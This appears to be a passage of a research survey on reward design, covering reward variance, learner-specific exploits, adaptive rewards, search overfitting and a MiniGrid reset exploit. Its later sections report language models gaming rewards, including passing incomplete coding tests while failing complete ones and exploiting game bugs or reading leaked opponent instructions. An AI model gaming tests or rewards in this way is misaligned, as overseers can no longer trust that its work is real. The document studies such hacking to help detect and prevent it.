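Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers and is usually trained on pairs of answers that people ranked. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best reward model depends on the language model it trains.

Policy-gradient training makes answers with above-average reward more likely. If a reward model gives nearly the same reward to every answer that the policy is likely to produce, training has little to work with. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

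Var = E [ (r(y) − E[r(y)])² ], with answers y drawn from the current policy

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance of the reward at the start of training. All else equal, dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and it covers any policy that generates answers token by token, as language models do.

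A second theorem concerns two reward models and two groups of starting policies. It assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer to a prompt, and only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose answers A and B are both good. Policies in the first group give A at least some fixed probability and almost never produce B, while those in the second group do the reverse. All the policies start with the same expected true reward. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for B.

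The first reward model then trains the first group within a bounded time but can take arbitrarily long to train the second group. The second reward model does the reverse. For example, if a policy produces A 20% of the time and B once in 10,000 answers, the reward variance is 0.64 with the first reward model and 0.0004 with the second.

To test this, the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models. They used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for people's true preferences. The table gives the increase in ArmoRM reward for the models with about a billion parameters, averaged over three runs. RLOO and GRPO are policy-gradient algorithms.

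| Language model | Algorithm | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
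| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

With RLOO, the Tulu reward model was the best for the fine-tuned Llama and the worst for the Instruct version of the same model. With GRPO, its lead on the fine-tuned Llama disappeared, and the four results differed by about as much as repeated runs do. Either the best reward model also depends on the algorithm, or part of the original lead was luck.

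Reward variance explains some of these results. On the fine-tuned Llama's own answers, the Tulu and GRM-Llama reward models ranked the same share of pairs correctly (73.7%), but Tulu's reward variance was higher (0.600 vs. 0.562). For the Instruct version, GRM-Llama had slightly higher accuracy and variance.

The results for Pythia-1B fit this explanation less well. GRM-Gemma had the lowest variance of the four reward models there and was only as accurate as GRM-Llama on Pythia-1B's own answers, yet it gave better results with both algorithms. The researchers say other factors remain to be found.

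The training method can also change how good a reward is. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this, however small the differences in its scores. With policy gradients, training on the same reward model can be arbitrarily slow. In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B improved more slowly with the true reward shrunk a thousandfold on half the prompts than with less accurate reward models.

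None of these reward models came from an outer loop that trained and scored inner learners, so they can't contain exploits selected by such a search. They still suit some learners better than others, so uneven transfer alone is weak evidence of a learner-specific exploit. PPO's poor results in the Hopper bandit, for example, could have a similar cause and involve no exploit.

### Telling compensation from exploitation

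The bird's bonus looks like a learner-specific exploit by the definition used so far, because it raises the designer's score only if the bird plans badly. But a designer who had to use a short-sighted bird would still want the bonus. To test whether a reward compensates for a learner's limit or exploits it, a designer can remove the limit by training the learner for longer or making it more capable. The reward's advantage over the task reward should then shrink to nothing if the reward compensates for the limit, and turn into a loss if it exploits the limit.

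The two-step illustration has an example of each. When the task reward has k = 1 and b = 1, its peak is in the right place, but the s = 0.5 learner approaches it slowly. The table shows where this learner is after more steps, with 1 as the target.

| Reward | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: k = 1, b = 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 1 |
| Steeper: k = 2, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
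| False peak: k = 1, b = 4/3 | 1 | 1.167 | 1.25 | 1.333 |

After two steps, the two learned rewards are equally good and both beat the task reward. After three, the reward with the false peak is worse than the task reward. The steeper reward stays ahead for longer, but the task reward eventually catches up.

A reward that passes this test may still not transfer. The steeper reward makes up for a small step size, but a learner with s = 1 never settles on the target with it. Compensation for one learner's limit can be useless to another, so a reward that works for every learner may not be the best one for any of them.

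The test also has to remove the right limit. Sorg and colleagues scored the bird's rewards over 10,000 steps during the search, and the rewards still helped when scored over 200,000 steps afterward. This suggests that their benefit doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it could still depend on planning depth.

Their Acrobot reward gives the agent the tip's height minus 0.1 at every step, without discounting, and the episode ends when the tip rises above 0.5. An agent that could keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would collect reward forever by never finishing. The reward did help over 50 episodes, so either the agents had not found such a motion or the weak motor makes it impossible. Testing the reward with much longer training or a more capable learner could show which.

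A fall in the designer's score can have other causes too. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall if training continues long enough. This is a general flaw in the reward that any sufficiently thorough learner could run into. Calling a flaw learner-specific also requires evidence that it helped the learners in the search but not others with the same training budget.

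Some rewards fall between the two categories. The large bonus for the agent that could not see distant worms is real compensation, but it would probably distract an agent that remembered where it had looked. The penalty for poor predictions should cause less trouble, because repairing the sensor of the agent in the dark room would improve its model and remove most of the penalty.

### Rewards that adapt to the learner

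The penalty for poor predictions fades because it depends on the learner's own model. Letting the reward take the learner's type or history as an input may therefore answer the argument that no reward can be best for every learner. Zheng and colleagues' recurrent reward network already received the learner's history, although every learner in their search used the same algorithm.

Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward during a single agent's lifetime, but their method uses knowledge of the agent's structure. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, need only the learner's current policy and a good target policy. They regularly choose a new reward that maximises a measure of how much the learner would improve. In its simplest form, for a single state, the measure is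 proportional to

I(R) = Σ π(a)² [A(a) − Ā] [R(a) − R̄]

The sum runs over the actions, π(a) is the learner's probability of taking action a, and A(a) is the action's advantage under the target policy. Ā and R̄ are the learner's averages of A and R. The measure is high when the better actions among those the learner tries get higher rewards.

In an invented example, a right action has reward 1 and advantage 0, and a wrong one has reward 0 and advantage −1. If the learner picks the right action with probability p, the measure is 2p²(1 − p)², which is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.016 at p = 0.1. This is twice the square of the reward variance, so in this simple case the measure is consistent with Razin and colleagues' claim that a learner gets little from a reward when it rarely tries anything different.

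Devidze and colleagues tested the method on two small navigation tasks with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Learning was faster with their adaptive rewards than with fixed ones, especially for a group of learners with five different starting policies. They warn that changing the reward during training could make learning unstable, so they updated the policy more often than the reward.

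The tests don't show whether the method can handle different algorithms. The measure treats the learning rate as a constant and drops it, so two learners with the same policy but different learning rates would get the same reward.

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) covers unknown learning rates. In one experiment, two learners repeatedly play a game in which each can hunt or gather. They get 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Learners often settle on gathering. A mediator can add to their rewards over 500 updates to lead them to hunt, and tries to keep the added rewards small.

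The learning rates vary randomly around either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator does not know which. The researchers designed one payment strategy for each type of learner and a third that estimates the type from the learners' past behaviour. The table shows how often the learners ended up close enough to the target.

| Strategy designed for | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
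|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Both, with an estimate of the type | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The strategy for fast learners usually failed with slow ones. The strategy for slow learners worked with both, but it cost 46% more than necessary with fast learners. The adaptive strategy avoided most of that extra cost but was less reliable with slow learners. A designer who cares mainly about reaching the target would do better to treat every learner as slow. All three strategies depended on the learners' current policies, so none is a fixed reward.

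Identifying a learner's type can require deliberate experiments. In another test, Huang and colleagues simulated ten agents, some of which slowed their learning when payments passed a threshold. Below it, they behaved exactly like ordinary agents. A mediator that had learned which payments to try identified almost all the types correctly within 30 steps, while choosing payments at random took more than 300. The mediator could observe samples of the learning rates directly, which made the problem easier.

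The method also assumes that the true learning rule is on a list of candidates. An algorithm missing from the list is still an unseen learner, and the mediator could misidentify it.

### Recent work on unknown learners

Work from 2026 on unknown learners mostly deals with uncertainty about their goals. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) consider a leader that must infer a follower's reward from its behaviour alone. Adding a potential to that reward would leave the follower's behaviour unchanged but distort the leader's calculations. They prove that combining observations from sufficiently different environments removes the distortion when rewards are linear in known features.

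Their leader changes the environment or its own behaviour but not the follower's reward. They also assume that the follower always finds its best policy, which excludes learners that stop early or take steps of the wrong size. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) adjusts rewards, but the unknown is again what the agents want. In ordinary reward design, *RDA* (2026) still defines the problem for a given learning algorithm.

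A reward that adapts to behaviour also gives the learner a reason to misrepresent itself. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a follower that knows how the leader estimates its type and can change its behaviour to influence the estimate. Over T rounds, the leader's unavoidable loss grows like log T if the follower can't manipulate, and in proportion to T if the follower can keep manipulating at a steady rate. A simple inner learner doesn't manipulate the estimate this way, but one that plans over its whole lifetime might learn to.

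Adapting to the learner can also undo the benefit of varied learners, as the two-step illustration shows. Suppose the first step uses k = 1 and b = 4/3 for everyone. The s = 0.5 learner moves to 2/3 and the s = 1 learner to 4/3, so their positions reveal their step sizes. If the reward then keeps b = 4/3 for the s = 0.5 learner and switches to b = 1 for the s = 1 learner, both land on 1 on the second step.

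A fixed reward that suited both learners could not have its peak at 4/3. The adaptive reward keeps that peak for the s = 0.5 learner, and the designer's score is still perfect. A third step takes that learner to 1.167, as it would if the search had included only that learner.

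## A searched reward that failed when a shortcut appeared

Varying the learners can expose a flaw in a reward only if some learner can run into that flaw during the search. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer searched for a reward, which stopped working when new learners were given an extra action that had done nothing during the search. Every learner used PPO with the same settings, so the study did not test learner variation. But the reward is a short formula, so we can work out what other learners could have changed.

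### Four needs and twelve numbers

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In UnlockPickup, it unlocks a door and picks up a box in the next room. The agent receives the task reward plus a learned reward modelled on needs such as hunger. Each of the four needs is relieved by one kind of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling (opening or closing a door, or opening a box).

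Each need h starts an episode at 0.5. It rises by a refill rate g on every step, falls by an amount s, the relief, when its event happens, and always stays between 0 and 1. The needs add up to a drive

V = Σ w h²

where w is the weight of each need. The reward for a step is the amount by which V falls. Four weights, four reliefs and four refill rates make twelve numbers to search.

Metoyer searched them with CMA-ES and random search. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of changes tend to work, tried 12 generations of ten candidates. Random search drew 120 candidates from the same ranges. Metoyer used each candidate to train three learners on each task for two million steps. The designer's score was the mean training-curve area, which is the success rate averaged over training. The searches took 1,440 PPO runs, and retesting the three best candidates from each method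 on ten new seeds per task took another 120.

The table shows the reward function that Metoyer selected from the CMA-ES search. The last column gives the reward for an event on the first step of an episode.

| Event | Weight | Relief | Steps to refill from empty | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 258 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | Never | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | Never | 0.24 |
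| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | Never | 0.10 |

Three of the needs never refill, so only the first pickup, drop and toggle in an episode earn any reward. The rewards add up to 0.64, the value of V at the start, and no policy can collect more in an episode because V cannot fall below zero. The reward is close to a potential with Φ = −V, but V can end at different values, so policies that leave the needs satisfied earn more.

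### Scores that fell on fresh seeds

| Method | Candidate | Search score | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 57 (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

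During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist. The fresh seeds reversed that order completely.

The fall fits the winner's curse. A measured score is the candidate's true score plus luck, and picking the highest measured score tends to pick good luck as well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average error. If the luck is independent between candidates, it becomes

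overstatement = (1 − q) × S × κ

Here S is the standard deviation of the measured scores and q is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ is how many standard deviations the best candidate is expected to lie above the average, about 1.54 for the best of ten.

In the final evaluation of the CMA-ES reward, scores across 20 seeds had a standard deviation of 0.058 on DoorKey and 0.187 on UnlockPickup. At that noise level, an average over both tasks with three seeds each has a standard error of about 0.057. If ten candidates were equally good and this noisy, the best measured score would be about 0.087 too high. With ten seeds per task, the overestimate would drop to about 0.048.

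The formula also suggests why CMA-ES was affected more. Its later candidates were concentrated around earlier successes, so their true scores were probably similar and luck had more influence on the ranking. Random candidates differ much more, which makes q larger. Candidates 92 and 94 also came from the same generation and shared their seeds, so one lucky set of seeds could have raised both scores.

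None of this explains why the random-search finalists improved. Metoyer points out that the two methods used different sets of fresh seeds, which may have favoured random search. The final evaluation used a third set for both methods. On that set, the CMA-ES reward stayed at 0.59 while the random-search reward fell from 0.63 to 0.58, so part of the random-search reward's earlier rise was probably luck.

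More seeds reduce this error for the same reason that more learners make an outer loop less noisy, but they require more runs. Using ten seeds per task throughout the search would have taken 4,800. More seeds can also make the search harder. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that the best settings found for Acrobot did more than four times worse on new seeds, but that tuning on more than three seeds generally lowered performance on the test seeds. Metoyer's approach of searching with few seeds and retesting only the finalists avoids most of the extra runs, but it cannot recover a good candidate that scored badly by chance in the first round.

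### A new task

Metoyer also tried the rewards on KeyCorridor, a task that neither search had used. The map has several doors, and the agent has to find a key in a side room, open a locked door and pick up an object. The CMA-ES reward did best, with a mean training-curve area of 0.457, compared with 0.298 for the random-search reward, 0.064 for a bonus for new views and 0.004 for the task reward alone. These were the three comparisons Metoyer had registered in advance.

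However, only 4 of its 20 learners solved the task. All 20 learners trained with a hand-designed reward that counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door solved it. The searched reward gives a bonus for the first door of any kind, so the agent may have used up that bonus before reaching the locked door. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

### A free reset

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, had already found that PPO failed when given a hand-designed reward of this kind and an action that reset the needs. The later study tested whether a searched reward would work better. MiniGrid's "done" action normally does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer trained 20 new learners on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and a version of "done" that set all four needs to zero. Another 20 learners had the ordinary version.

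A reset on the first step gives a reward of 0.64, equal to the entire starting drive. Because this reward is positive, Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse.

| Measure | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean training-curve area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Learners that solved DoorKey | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Learned reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Steps spent on "done", all of training | 1.4% | 10.3% |
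| Steps spent on "done", final tenth | 0.004% | 7.9% |
| Policy entropy at the end | 0.387 | 1.516 |

The collapse left the learners performing worse than learners with no learned reward. PPO with only the task reward had a mean area of 0.286 on DoorKey, although those runs used different seeds.

With a policy entropy of 1.516, the agents were still acting quite randomly. Policy entropy measures how random the choice of action is, and it reaches 1.946 when all seven actions are equally likely. A fully random agent would press "done" on 14.3% of steps, nearly twice as often as these agents did at the end. Tampering with one's own reward signal is often called wireheading, but these agents did not press a button endlessly, as that term suggests.

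Most presses gave almost no reward. After the first press, only the need for new views can grow back. The agents pressed about once every 13 steps, and at that rate a typical later press gives a reward of at most about 0.001. The agents with the reset collected only 0.045 more learned reward per episode than the agents that solved the task.

Under the formula, one press of "done" empties the needs for pickups, drops and toggles for the rest of the episode, which removes the rewards that would have encouraged the agent to pick up the key and open the door. In Metoyer's earlier study, the shortest solution to DoorKey took 17 steps in a typical layout, and a random agent has only about a 7% chance of going 17 steps without pressing "done". New learners would therefore usually lose these rewards before they could help.

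That explains why the reward stopped helping, but not why results fell below those of the task reward alone. In the earlier study, Metoyer suggested that frequent rewards for pressing might outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal, but this remains untested.

### Could varied learners have revealed the problem?

"Done" had no effect during the search, so no learner's score could depend on how much reward a reset would yield, whether the learner used PPO, Q-learning or a much larger network. An average or a worst case over many learners only combines these scores, so it contains no information about the reset either.

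A search with other learners might have ended with different weights, but the formula makes it hard for a reward to be both useful and safe. Emptying a need gives a reward of wh², whether the agent does it through the intended event or a reset. A useful event gives a positive reward only if its need has a positive weight, and then resetting that need does too. The random-search reward has a slightly negative weight for drops, yet a reset on the first step would still give 0.175. Large negative weights on other needs could cancel this, but nothing in a search without resets would favour them. Metoyer tested the reset only with the CMA-ES reward.

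The exploit therefore comes from the reward and the environment, and any learner that presses the button can get the reward for it. The damage can still depend on the learner. The best plan is to press the button once and then solve the task, which earns about 1.6 in DoorKey before discounting. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.64. A learner that explored better than PPO might find this plan, and then the reset would do little harm.

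The earlier study varied one PPO setting, advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. The hand-designed reward had three needs, and Metoyer tried two refill rates. Each table cell shows the number of learners out of 20. Farming means repeatedly earning the same reward, usually by dropping the key and picking it up again.

| Refill per step | Normalisation | Farmed, no reset | Solved, no reset | Solved, with reset |
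|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1/40 | On | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Farming depended on the learner. At the faster refill rate, it appeared only with normalisation on, so an outer loop that used both settings would have detected the lower scores. At a still faster rate, the farmers' total learned reward was negative because their other needs filled up. The failure with the reset occurred under both settings, but this is a small range of learners, since Metoyer did not vary PPO's bonus for randomness, its learning rate or its network size in either study.

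Penalising the reset worked better than changing normalisation. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 learners solved DoorKey, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits, such as a reset, in the environments used for the search. Varying the learner could then help, because the outer loop could check whether a reward still works with learners other than PPO when a reset is available.

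### Exploits that only stronger learners find

An exploit can also exist throughout the search without affecting any score if no learner is capable enough to find it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

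One reward was meant to shorten motorway journeys but measured the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge from the slip road while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Large networks learned to keep the merging car stopped on the slip road, which let the many cars on the motorway go faster. An outer loop with only small learners would have given this reward a good score. Longer training and finer control of the actions also exposed flaws in some of the tests.

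Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in language models. They trained the models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests that could be exploited in three ways. With the same reward and training budget, 8% of answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed these tests but failed nearly all of a complete set. The share rose to 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. Three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar rates, between 45% and 50%. Mixing those families in a learner population would have added variety but revealed little more about this flaw than a single family, and much less than mixing sizes.

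As in the two-step illustration, a short training run can hide a flaw even when the learners are large enough to find it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and noted when at least half of a model's answers first exploited them. That point shifted with the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems, and differed between repeats of the same run. Models that exploited the loopholes more often before training did not reliably reach that point sooner.

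If the outer loop averages scores, a few strong learners may not be enough to rule out an exploitable reward. Suppose weak learners trained on reward A get a designer's score of 100, but strong learners find an exploit and score 20. All learners trained on reward B score 95. With one strong learner in 20, A averages 96 and wins. B wins only if more than one learner in 16 is strong. A worst-case criterion would choose B with just one strong learner, if that learner trains long enough to find the exploit.

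However, a learner that is better at finding one kind of exploit can be worse at finding another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and counted how often already trained language models used them. GPT-5.4 mini exploited a bug in the game's code in 40% of its trials but never read a leaked copy of its opponent's instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in 8% of its trials and read the instructions in 34%. A population chosen because its learners find one kind of exploit could easily miss another.

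Weaker models sometimes do worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features and hid tests that combined those features. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden tests. This may partly reflect a lack of skill, since combining features is harder. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also exploited flawed rewards less often, though the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the best conditions tested. An outer loop that used only strong learners could therefore miss flaws that mainly affect weak ones.
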